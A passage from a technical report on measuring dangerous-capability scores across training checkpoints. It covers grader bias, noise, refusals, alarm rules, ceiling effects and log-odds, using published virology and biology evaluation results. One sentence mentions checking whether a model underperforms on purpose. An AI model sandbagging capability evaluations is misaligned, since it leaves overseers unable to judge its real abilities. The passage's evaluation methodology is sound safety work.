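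The sample also needs to be fairly large. In the FUSE harm sample, the gap between grader and experts varied from answer to answer with a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that much variation, a sample of 50 answers estimates the average gap only to within about 4.5 points either way, and narrowing that to 2 points would take about 250 answers. Specialists don't need to grade that many if the model is far from the cutoff. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 on Anthropic's AI research suite, where the cutoff is 0.6. Its true score would be at the cutoff only if the grading had missed about 40% of what the model got right, which is unlikely because Anthropic describes the scoring as mostly objective.

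The developer can then correct the scores or move the cutoff, with the same result. In the example with four checkpoints, a true score of 0.80 corresponds to 0.78 with the old grader and 0.84 with the new one. Corrected scores are more uncertain because dividing by $1-a-b$ magnifies sampling error, by 18% for the old grader and 47% for the new one. Researchers at UK AISI propose a statistical model that estimates the difference between human and automatic graders together with the main results, and includes the uncertainty in both. It can also account for answer length and which model wrote the answer.

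Specialists should also grade some answers from recent checkpoints, because the share of wrongly credited items can grow during training. If they grade only early answers, the correction may be out of date by the time the score approaches the cutoff.

When a developer has to change graders, it should run the new one on the saved answers from every earlier checkpoint and publish both series. It should also regrade the expert baseline, as it should after changing the rubric. Dev and colleagues paid about $0.16 to grade 48 answers with GPT-4.1, so regrading ten checkpoints on a test of that size would cost less than $2. Regrading removes the false jump, but it can't show which grader is right, so the developer still needs the specialists' sample. Even a fixed, well-calibrated grader may give the same answer a different score on a second run.

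## Noise between checkpoints and rules for declaring a crossing

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on Anthropic's first long virology task and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, on either side of the 0.80 cutoff. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. Each time a developer tests a checkpoint, chance could put the score on the wrong side of the cutoff, so the developer needs to know how much its scores vary by chance and how to respond to the first score above the cutoff.

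### Four sources of error

Suppose a test has $n$ tasks, the model attempts each one $k$ times, and a grader marks every answer $g$ times. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard deviation) is

$$\text{Var}(S) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{grade}}^2}{nkg} + \sigma_{\text{step}}^2$$

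Here $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ is the spread in the model's scores from one task to another, $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ is the spread between attempts at the same task, and $\sigma_{\text{grade}}$ is the spread between repeated gradings of the same answer. The last term, $\sigma_{\text{step}}$, comes from training. Each training step adjusts the model using a small batch of examples, so a checkpoint can be slightly better or worse at the tested tasks than the overall trend. (A grader that is always too generous adds a constant offset, which this formula leaves out.)

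With invented but plausible values for 20 tasks, five attempts at each and one grading per answer, the errors are:

| Source | Spread | Resulting error in the test score |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Sampling of answers | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Grading | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Training step | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The choice of tasks causes the largest error, but all the checkpoints share that error if they take the same test. If these 20 tasks happen to be too easy by 0.045, a checkpoint whose true ability on such tasks is 0.77 will score about 0.815, and the rest of the curve will be too high by about the same amount. This error doesn't make the curve jump between checkpoints. The other three errors do differ between checkpoints, and together they have a standard deviation of about 0.02.

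The difference between two checkpoints' scores on the same tasks therefore has a standard deviation of 0.028. It would be 0.069 if the developer drew 20 new tasks for each checkpoint. Keeping the tasks fixed is better for following a trend, but the developer then can't tell from the series itself whether the whole curve is too high or too low. Only more tasks or better-chosen ones would help with that, since rerunning the test repeats the same selection. The error from task selection also doesn't cancel completely between checkpoints, because training can improve a model on some tasks more than on others.

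A test with only one task is much noisier. With the same assumptions and five attempts, the noise between checkpoints would be about 0.06 and the shared task error would be 0.20.

Published margins of error often come with no explanation of which errors they cover. On the creative biology questions, Anthropic reported 0.45 ± 0.08 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.41 ± 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. If those margins mostly reflect differences between questions, they exaggerate the uncertainty about the 0.04 gap, since both models answered the same questions. Subtracting the scores question by question would give a more precise estimate of the gap. But the full margins would still apply to a comparison of either score with a fixed cutoff.

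### How much scores vary in practice

Testing one checkpoint repeatedly on the same tasks isolates the errors from answers and grading. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports a standard deviation across such tests of 0.005 to 0.013 for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and 0.042 to 0.056 for one with 4 billion. The smallest model also had the highest scores, so it presumably took a different test, which may explain its extra noise. The smallest model scored 0.662 at step 140, which *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* counts as matching the older method's peak of 0.665 at step 230. With so much noise, it is very uncertain that the crossing happened at step 140.

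Two rubric-graded tests give similar figures for variation between runs. Almeida and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.022 between complete runs of their web-search test. World Class Bio, a test by SecureBio, has 96 open-ended biology questions, each graded against lists of what an answer must and must not contain. A pre-release checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% ± 0.6% on it over at least ten runs. If the ± value is the standard error of a ten-run average, the standard deviation between single runs was about 1.9 percentage points, or 0.019. Neither figure includes variation from the training step, so scores from a series of checkpoints would vary more.

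Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied variation during training. The team, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, defined a benchmark's noise as the relative standard deviation of the last $n$ checkpoints of one training run. If their scores are $m_1, \dots, m_n$ with average $\bar m$, then

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

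On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy spanned 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. Thirty independent draws from a bell curve span about 4.1 standard deviations on average, so this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A multiple-choice test needs no grader and usually no random sampling of answers, so nearly all of this variation probably came from training.

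The team also trained 20 models of this size, changing only the random starting values in ten and only the order of the training data in the other ten. Benchmark scores that varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with $R^2$ values of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). This is useful because few developers can afford to train a large model twice to measure the variation between runs directly.

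Heineman and colleagues found that averaging scores over the last few checkpoints modestly improved predictions. They used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model, judged by average score across 30 benchmarks. These predictions were right 68.9% of the time with single checkpoints and 71.3% with averaged ones. Averaging also reduced the error in predicting a large model's score from 1.03% to 0.86%, although it helped on only 20 of the 30 individual benchmarks. Smoothing the scores during training made the models' final ranking easier to predict from almost any point in the run.

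They also found that some benchmarks, such as the question-answering test BoolQ, have little statistical variability but a lot of noise between checkpoints. The formula allows for this, since adding tasks doesn't shrink $\sigma_{\text{step}}$.

These benchmarks test knowledge, maths and code, and no developer appears to have published a similar measurement for a hazard rubric. One of the study's best remedies was to score the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of whether it gets the answer right. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio on the maths test GSM8K from 1.2 to 7.0, but it can't be applied to an open-ended laboratory plan, which has no single correct text to assign a probability to.

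A developer could still measure the noise on its own rubric by taking the standard deviation of scores from ten neighbouring checkpoints during a flat stretch of training. If scores are rising, the standard deviation also includes real progress, so the changes between neighbouring checkpoints give a better estimate. For independent, normally distributed errors, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.89 times the average absolute change.

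Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, published such changes for a small Hindi language model. The average change between checkpoints was below 0.01 on most of ten benchmarks, which implies noise below about 0.009. They also recorded when the model's score on each benchmark first exceeded chance by five percentage points. On the Hindi version of ARC, this happened after 80,000 steps, with a score of 0.301 against a cutoff of 0.300. The scores were rising steadily, so the crossing was probably real, but its timing could easily be off by a checkpoint or more. On a test of movie-review sentiment, the model passed the cutoff at the first checkpoint, with 0.387 against 0.380, but its scores then tended to fall. Fatimah and colleagues later dropped the test as too unreliable.

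### Refusals, prompts and test software

Scores can also shift because a model starts refusing tasks, which is neither noise nor a change in ability. Refusal training usually comes late, so a model's score can fall while its ability rises. Suppose an early checkpoint refuses nothing and averages 0.78, and a later one refuses 10% of the tasks and averages 0.84 on the rest. If refusals count as zero, the later checkpoint averages only 0.76 overall.

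SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It ran its scored tests on the later one and compared it with other models, so the results don't show how scores changed between the two checkpoints. They do show that the treatment of refusals can change which model ranks higher. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores leave out the attempts in which a model refused. On World Class Bio, the corrected score was 57.2% for GPT-5.4 and 53.2% for the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and the checkpoint refused 4.9%. If refusals counted as zero, GPT-5.4 would score about 48% and the checkpoint at least 50.6%.

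Excluding refusals from the score can mislead too. On another of these tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and beat the checkpoint on the few it answered, but those few may not have been typical. Excluding refusals can also discard evidence of ability. On one protein-design task, every run of the checkpoint included a refusal, but the model often went on to offer an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task. Developers should therefore publish the score with refusals counted as zero, the score on answered tasks, and any credit earned by runs that included a refusal.

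Public leaderboards have the same problem. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself. It stayed at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures.

Helpful-only models, which lack refusal training, reduce this problem but introduce other inconsistencies. In May 2025, Anthropic combined results from two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 into one score on the second virology task, using a helpful-only model for a part that the main model refused. On the first task, the final versions of both Claude 4 models scored higher than their helpful-only versions. Testing both versions is safer than assuming that the helpful-only one will always score higher.

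Prompts can shift a score in either direction. Prompts tuned to Sonnet 3.7 may be part of the reason why Opus 4 scored lower on Anthropic's AI research suite. Those were different models, but the same could happen within a training run. Anthropic refines its prompts by studying where models fail, so a later checkpoint may get better prompts than an earlier one. Running both checkpoints with both sets of prompts would separate the effects, as in this invented example:

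| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A chart that showed 0.70 followed by 0.80 would suggest a gain of 0.10, but training contributed only 0.02 to 0.04 of it.

Results also depend on the software around the model. On one code-optimisation task, Anthropic measured a 190-fold speedup from Claude Opus 4.6 with its standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold. Anthropic also found a bug that limited how much text some models could handle at once, and reran the tests on Opus 4.6 to check the effect.

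Even a faithful rewrite of a test can change how models rank. In September 2026, Anthropic updated its software for VCT. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the changes meaningful, and all four scores are far above its cutoff. Near a cutoff, a shift of 0.04 could decide the result. Developers should rerun earlier checkpoints after such a change, just as they should after replacing a grader.

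### Choosing among snapshots

For each automated biology test of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest score across snapshots, including a helpful-only version, as an upper estimate of the model's capabilities. This is cautious, but some crossings will occur only because the highest score was picked. If three equally capable snapshots each have noise of 0.02, the highest of their scores will be 0.017 too high on average, and with ten snapshots it will be 0.031 too high. The model's score of 0.81 could therefore come from snapshots that typically score a little under 0.80. Anthropic doesn't give the number of snapshots, which also makes it hard to compare the score with another model's.

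It is still useful to look at every snapshot because their strengths can differ. Anthropic found in 2025 that some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy tests. It included all the scores from every snapshot in its report to the people deciding on safeguards. The report therefore showed the strongest evidence in each area, although no single snapshot necessarily had all of those abilities.

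Anthropic tested Sonnet 4 on training a simulated four-legged robot, a task that doesn't use a rubric, and scaled the scores so that the cutoff was 1. An earlier snapshot scored right at the cutoff, while the final model's highest score was 0.35. (The card's summary lists Sonnet 4's score as about 1, apparently from the earlier snapshot.) The difference may be partly luck, since the final model's figure comes from its best run and results on this task vary a lot. But if the earlier snapshot really was better, the developer shouldn't dismiss its score, because later training may have weakened the skill without removing it, and further training might bring it back.

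Developers also use noisy scores to choose which checkpoint to ship. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a quick 19-item test for this purpose. Scores went up and down between nearby checkpoints, falling as low as 14. Both shipped models had the top score in their training run. On a 0-to-1 scale, one item is worth 0.05, and a drop from 18 items to 14 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.74. Each run had an unbroken stretch of checkpoints with at least 18 items correct, which suggests the high scores weren't all luck.

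*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training models, describes a team that picked checkpoints using 36 questions. When the team retested the top checkpoints on 500 samples, their scores fell by 7 to 11 points. With accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ±16 points for 36 questions and ±4 for 500. (Checkpoints that answer the same 36 questions share some of that error, so the margin on the gap between them is probably smaller.) The best version of the model was still the best of its family on the larger test, so the main effect of selection was to inflate its score. That inflation would matter a great deal when comparing the score with a cutoff.

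A developer can correct for this by retesting the chosen snapshot with new attempts and using only the new score. Retesting on new tasks can also show whether the original tasks happened to suit that snapshot.

### False crossings in a long series

Suppose a model's true score stays at 0.77 throughout training, the cutoff is 0.80, and the noise is 0.02. A score has to be 1.5 standard deviations too high to cross the cutoff, which happens 6.7% of the time. Over 20 independent checkpoints, the chance of at least one false crossing is

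$$1-(1-0.067)^{20} \approx 75\%$$

If the developer waits for two crossings in a row, the chance falls to about 8%, but a real capability takes longer to detect. If the true score jumps to 0.81, the first crossing comes after 1.4 checkpoints on average, and the first two in a row after 3.5. With tests every two weeks, waiting for two in a row adds about a month.

Real crossings can be narrow. On Anthropic's AI research suite, where the cutoff is 0.6, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 and Mythos Preview scored 0.65. The Opus 4.5 score alone would be weak evidence of a crossing. Three successive scores above the cutoff are harder to explain by random variation, although all three models could have benefited from the same easy tasks.

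There are other ways to limit false alarms:

- A developer can smooth the series, for example by comparing the average of the last three scores with the cutoff.
- It can use a confidence bound and raise the alarm only if the score is above 0.80 by more than the margin of error. For a one-sided 95% bound, the margin is $1.645 \times 0.02 = 0.033$.
- It can keep a cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control that adds up small excesses until they amount to something.

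For the cumulative sum, the developer picks a reference value somewhat below the cutoff, such as 0.79, and updates a running total $C_t$ after each score $S_t$:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + S_t - 0.79)$$

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule adds each score's difference from a reference value, here 0.79, to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, here 0.04. If the scores are 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.82, the totals are 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06, so the alarm comes at the fifth checkpoint. A rule that requires two consecutive scores above 0.80 would not raise an alarm on this series.

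This table compares the rules. The delays are approximate averages after a sudden rise from 0.77, rounded to the nearest half checkpoint.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in 20 checkpoints | Checkpoints until alarm, true score 0.81 | Checkpoints until alarm, true score 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score above 0.80 | 75% | 1.5 | 1 |
| Two in a row above 0.80 | 8% | 3.5 | 2 |
| Average of last three above 0.80 | 7% | 3 | 2 |
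| Lower 95% bound above 0.80 | 2% | 8 | 2.5 |
| Cumulative sum | 7% | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The cumulative sum is slightly faster than the other rules with a similar false-alarm rate, because it uses the size of each score and not just whether it crossed the cutoff. But a model that stays at 0.79, just below the cutoff, would trigger it after about ten checkpoints on average. Requiring two scores in a row above the cutoff is nearly as good and much easier to explain to whoever has to act on the result. The lower confidence bound suits confirming that a model has a capability, but it is a poor early warning, since a model at 0.81 would pass eight checkpoints before triggering it. To rule a capability out, the developer should require the upper bound, which is the score plus the margin, to stay below the cutoff.

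These figures assume that noise is independent across checkpoints. If errors persist from one checkpoint to the next, repeated testing creates fewer separate chances of a false alarm, but waiting for a second crossing also gives less protection. When all 20 checkpoints have the same error, both rules give a false alarm 6.7% of the time.

No rule in the table protects against error caused by the choice of tasks. If the tasks are easy enough to raise scores by 0.03, a model with a true score of 0.77 will average 0.80, and the chance of two crossings in a row somewhere in the series is 98%. The developer could therefore see repeated high scores and still be wrong about the model's ability.

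Smoothing over neighbouring checkpoints estimates the trend, which matters for predicting where training is heading. When deciding whether to release one particular checkpoint, the developer should give it more attempts, because its departure from the trend is part of what it can do. With the error sizes in the earlier table, raising the attempts per task from 5 to 25 would lower the total noise only from 0.020 to 0.016. The remaining noise comes from the training step and is a real property of the checkpoint. Anthropic sensibly bases its decisions on both the release candidate and the trend, but it doesn't explain how it weighs them.

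### What an alarm costs

A 75% chance of a false alarm is unacceptable if every alarm stops a training run, and may be fine if an alarm only means running the test again. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the capability, given everything the developer knows. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when

$$p \times \text{cost of a miss} \;>\; (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

or equivalently when

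$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The contrasting-groups formula turns this into a cutoff once it also includes $\pi$, the probability before the test that the model has the capability. Suppose scores average $\mu_1 = 0.83$ with the capability and $\mu_0 = 0.77$ without it, with noise of $\sigma = 0.02$ either way. The best cutoff is

$$c = \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)$$

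Take a prior probability of 10% and let a miss cost 1,000 units. With invented costs for three possible responses, the results are:

| Response | Cost if unnecessary | Worthwhile if probability exceeds | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test again | 1 | 0.1% | 0.77 |
| Expert review | 20 | 2% | 0.79 |
| Full safeguards | 100 | 9% | 0.80 |

The cutoff for rerunning the test is so low that about half of the checkpoints without the capability would score above it. Over 20 such checkpoints, that means about ten unnecessary reruns, which together cost half as much as one expert review. A model with the capability would score below the cutoff only about once in a thousand tests. This calculation assumes that a rerun would prevent every miss. If reruns prevent only some misses, the cutoff should be a little higher.

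A rerun can also settle many cases before the developer has to pay for specialists. In this example, a score of 0.80 leaves the probability at 10%, just enough to justify full safeguards. If a rerun gives 0.77, the probability drops to about 0.1%. If the rerun gives 0.81, the probability rises to 33%, and the developer should call in the specialists and probably apply the safeguards while they work.

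Those probabilities overstate how much a rerun helps, because a rerun repeats any error from the choice of tasks and any quirk of that checkpoint. Specialists can catch some of what a rerun misses by reading the answers and judging whether the plans would work, but their time is scarcer. If they had to read every answer set that scored above 0.77, most would be false alarms, and they might start to read less carefully.

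## Scores near the ceiling

Scores near the top of a checklist are hard to interpret because they barely rise when a model improves and can fall for reasons that have little to do with ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 on Anthropic's first long virology task in 2025. A year later Claude Mythos 5.1, a much more capable model, scored 0.81.

### Why equal steps in score stop being equal

An improving model tends to meet the easy items on a checklist first, so the last few points take the most improvement. Even if all the items are equally hard, the score flattens near the top. A common way to describe this is a curve that gives the chance of meeting an item from the model's ability $\theta$ and the item's difficulty $\beta$:

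$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

If every item has difficulty 0, equal steps in ability produce smaller and smaller gains:

| Ability | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Ability has no natural unit, so these steps are equal only on the curve's own scale. But counting missed items supports a similar conclusion. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the share of items the model misses, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 halves it again. The last items can also matter most to the user. In the dye example, the step from 0.8 to 1 makes answer A usable.

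### Why the ceiling is often below 1

A perfect answer can still lose points. Experts may dispute some items, other items may demand one approach when another works just as well, and the grader may miss items that the answer meets. Let $d$ be the share of items that even a perfect answer fails, $b$ the grader's chance of missing a met item and $a$ its chance of crediting an unmet one. The highest score a model can expect is then

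$$\text{ceiling} = (1-d)(1-b) + d\,a$$

With $d = 0.05$, $b = 0.05$ and $a = 0.10$, the ceiling is 0.91.

The ceiling can also differ between models. On Anthropic's biology test with ten targets, Claude Opus 4.8 passed seven and Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, passed none. Anthropic believes this was mainly because Mythos Preview chose a reasonable approach that the grading script wrongly penalized. Later results look similar. Claude Opus 5 passed seven, Claude Mythos 5 passed two and Mythos 5.1 passed one. If the stronger models prefer an approach that the script rejects, their ceiling is lower than that of the weaker models.

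A developer can estimate the ceiling by asking specialists to write the best answer they can, with no time limit, and then grading it the same way as a model's answer. If an answer that the specialists all consider flawless scores 0.91, a model at 0.90 has almost no room to improve. Specialists could also review the items that every strong model misses, since those are the most likely to be faulty.

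### Anthropic's virology scores

Anthropic has published these scores for its two long virology tasks:

| Model | Date | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.845 | 0.912 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
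| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.802 | 0.872 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.7, which came out shortly after Mythos Preview, scored 0.82 on the first task. (Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 had exceeded both of Sonnet 4.5's scores, but 0.845 is lower than 0.89.)

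The May 2026 card also breaks the scores down into the two parts of each task:

| | Design part | Protocol part | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, Mythos Preview | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Task 1, Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Task 2, Mythos Preview | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Task 2, Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In all four rows, the end-to-end score equals the product of the scores on the two parts. Anthropic doesn't describe the calculation, but four matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the scores are multiplied, the rule falls between fractional and complete-answer scoring, and a model that scores equally on both parts needs about 0.89 on each to reach 0.80.

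Multiplying the part scores also lowers the ceiling. If each part had a ceiling of 0.91, the end-to-end ceiling would be about 0.83, barely above the cutoff. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.89 suggests that the first task's ceiling was higher than that, at least in 2025. On the second task, Anthropic attributed the gains between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the Claude 4 models to the design part. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 both now score 1.00 on that part, so further progress in design can't raise the score.

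### Whether the scoring changed

The February 2026 switch from pass@5 to best-of-5 on the second task may have changed only the name, since Anthropic compared Opus 4.6's 0.90 directly with Opus 4.5's 0.912. The cards from April 2026 onwards report an "end-to-end score" without the number of attempts.

The tasks seem to have changed little. Anthropic wrote in April and May 2026 that it had not modified them. In June, it made compatibility changes that also fixed some tool errors that had affected Opus 4.8. The corrected scores were only slightly different.

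The choice of snapshot is a bigger problem. Mythos Preview's and Opus 5's scores are each the highest across several snapshots, but Anthropic ran these tests on one earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Picking the best of three snapshots adds nearly 0.02 in the earlier example, which would be almost half of the difference between Mythos Preview's 0.81 and Mythos 5's 0.77.

Anthropic instead attributes the drop to Mythos 5's answers, which it found were typically shorter than Opus 4.7's and often skipped small sub-steps that the rubric rewards. It doesn't consider the drop a real loss of ability relevant to CB-1. That is plausible, because losing about 2 points on each part is enough to explain the lower score. If each part had 45 items, that would be one more missed item per part.

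### What a flat or falling series shows

The seven scores on the first task from February 2026 onwards, including Opus 4.7's, average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Four are above Anthropic's cutoff of 0.80 and three are below it. Because the scores are flat and the cutoff is in the middle of them, the next model is about as likely to score above it as below it, and a score above it would add almost no information.

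Other evidence shows that the models did improve in biology. On VCT, a virology knowledge test where scores are further from the maximum, the score rose from 0.397 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.574 for Mythos Preview. Over the same period, the score on the first virology task fell from 0.89 to 0.81. This contrast is a good reason to distrust the flat series as a measure of progress, though it doesn't prove a ceiling because the two tests measure different skills.

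Mythos 5 is an even clearer case. Its score on the first task tied for the lowest since Sonnet 4, yet Anthropic, which judged that the model fell short of CB-2, called that verdict "much less clear" than for earlier models. In a crop-protection exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outscored all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. If the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so this result alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic considered the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence about CB-2, and nothing in the virology scores pointed toward CB-2.

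Scores that stay flat near the ceiling therefore don't show that a dangerous capability has stopped growing. A drop in scores is just as ambiguous until someone reads the answers and finds out which items the new model missed.

### What "saturated" means

Anthropic has used "saturated" for two different situations. In May 2025, it applied the term to VCT and the METR deduplication task, although models still got most of the VCT questions wrong and failed most of their runs on the METR task. Both tests could still measure large improvements, but they could no longer show that a model was below the cutoff.

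In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its automated tests for the next safety level were "largely saturated" and no longer helped rule a capability out. Mythos Preview later saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests. Anthropic then stopped reporting AI research tasks scored from 0 to 1, because they no longer distinguished recent generations of models, but kept tasks with no maximum score, such as speeding up a program as much as possible.

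A developer that calls a test saturated should say whether models have passed the cutoff but still have room to improve, or are near the maximum score. A higher cutoff may be enough in the first case but won't help in the second.

### What a saturated test can still do

A low score on a saturated test is still informative. Suppose that 95% of models with a certain capability score above 0.80, and so do 50% of models without it. If a developer starts with even odds that its model has the capability, a score above 0.80 raises the probability only to 66%, while a lower score reduces it to 9%.

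An old test is still useful for smaller or cheaper models, where a low score could support lighter safeguards. It can also reveal faults. If a new model scores 0.50 where its predecessors scored 0.80, the developer should check for refusals, broken tools or deliberate underperformance before concluding that the model is weak.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards leave out several tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. The omission matters little for its leading models, which get the CB-1 safeguards regardless of their scores. Anthropic gives this policy as its reason for working on better CB-2 tests before improving the CB-1 ones.

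A high score is much harder to use than a low one. In September 2026, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. This was reasonable, but it means the test can no longer show whether a strong model has crossed the threshold.

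### Plotting log-odds

The simplest remedy is to stretch the top of the scale by plotting the log-odds of the score:

$$L = \ln\frac{S}{1-S}$$

On this scale, the step from 0.80 to 0.90 is 0.81 and the step from 0.90 to 0.95 is 0.75, so they are about the same size. The noise also grows, as it does here for a test with 100 independent items:

| Score | Log-odds | Noise in the score | Noise in the log-odds |
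|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.030 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.022 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 1.01 |

A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is about 1.3 times its noise on either scale. The gain looks bigger on the new scale but is no easier to distinguish from chance.

Converting scores to log-odds can also make accidental changes in score look bigger. On the second virology task, the score rose from 0.72 for Opus 4 to 0.94 for Mythos Preview, then fell to 0.87 for Mythos 5.1. The fall reverses about a third of the rise on the ordinary scale, but nearly half of it in log-odds. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as generally more capable than its predecessors, so it seems unlikely that it lost that much ability.

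A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so Mythos Preview's 1.00 on the design part of the second task could not be plotted on a log-odds scale. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half an item to both the met and the missed counts, but the result then depends on the length of the checklist. A perfect score becomes log-odds of 3.7 with 20 items and 6.0 with 200.

The log-odds formula also assumes a ceiling of 1. If the real ceiling is 0.95, a developer should replace $1-S$ with $0.95-S$, and the step from 0.80 to 0.90 grows from 0.81 to 1.22. The size of steps near the top therefore depends heavily on the ceiling, which the developer may not know. Log-odds help a developer judge whether progress is slowing, but they can't change which models cross a cutoff, because the same formula converts both the cutoff and the scores.

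### Item response models

Item response models, which exam boards use to compare candidates who took different papers, fit the curve from the start of this section to real results. They estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty, and usually how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones. With that last estimate, they can give more weight to the items that separate models most sharply, which a simple log-odds plot can't do.

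Converting the scores can't recover information that the test never collected. An item is most informative when a model has an even chance of meeting it. A hundred items that the model meets 99% of the time provide about as much information as four that it meets half the time.

Anthropic has applied this kind of model to whole benchmarks, using a method adapted from the research group Epoch AI. Its index combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks and can score a model that has taken only some of them. But most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position on the index was very uncertain. Anthropic found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend, and said the choice of benchmarks was its greatest uncertainty. Because the index measures general capability, a developer could use it to tell that a flat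 series of biology scores is suspicious, but not to replace that series.

For a single checklist, a developer would need item-by-item results from many models, but Anthropic publishes only totals for its virology tasks. The simplest version also assumes that an item is equally difficult for every model of the same ability. Mythos 5 tends to skip small sub-steps, which breaks that assumption, so a change in style would probably show up as a loss of ability.

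### Requiring every item

Complete-answer scoring leaves more room for scores to rise, since most answers can still miss at least one checklist item when the average fractional score is above 0.90. Developers can usually apply it to saved answers without running the test again.

Requiring an answer to pass every item works badly if the checklist or the grader is even slightly unreliable, because one item wrongly marked as missed fails a perfect answer. If an item always rejects a valid approach, every answer using that approach scores 0. Anthropic's ten-target test requires all five criteria for each target, which is probably part of why one penalized approach lowered Mythos Preview's result so much. Specialists should check every item before a developer adopts this rule. The old cutoff of 0.80 would no longer apply.

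### Harder tasks and an overlap period

If nearly every answer is good, only harder tasks can show which model is better. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had similar scores on Anthropic's automated biology tests, so Anthropic also gave them a harmless protein-design project with a 24-hour limit and a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, when it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are far too few for a reliable score, but they revealed a weakness that the shorter tests had not shown.

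A new test starts a new series, so a developer should run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. Suppose four models take both:

| Model | Old test | New test | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 1.61 |

The new test is harder by about 1.70 in log-odds, so a score of 0.80 on the old test corresponds to 0.42 on the new one. If a fifth model scores 0.75 on the new test, that score corresponds to 0.94 on the old one, which the old test might not have been able to measure.

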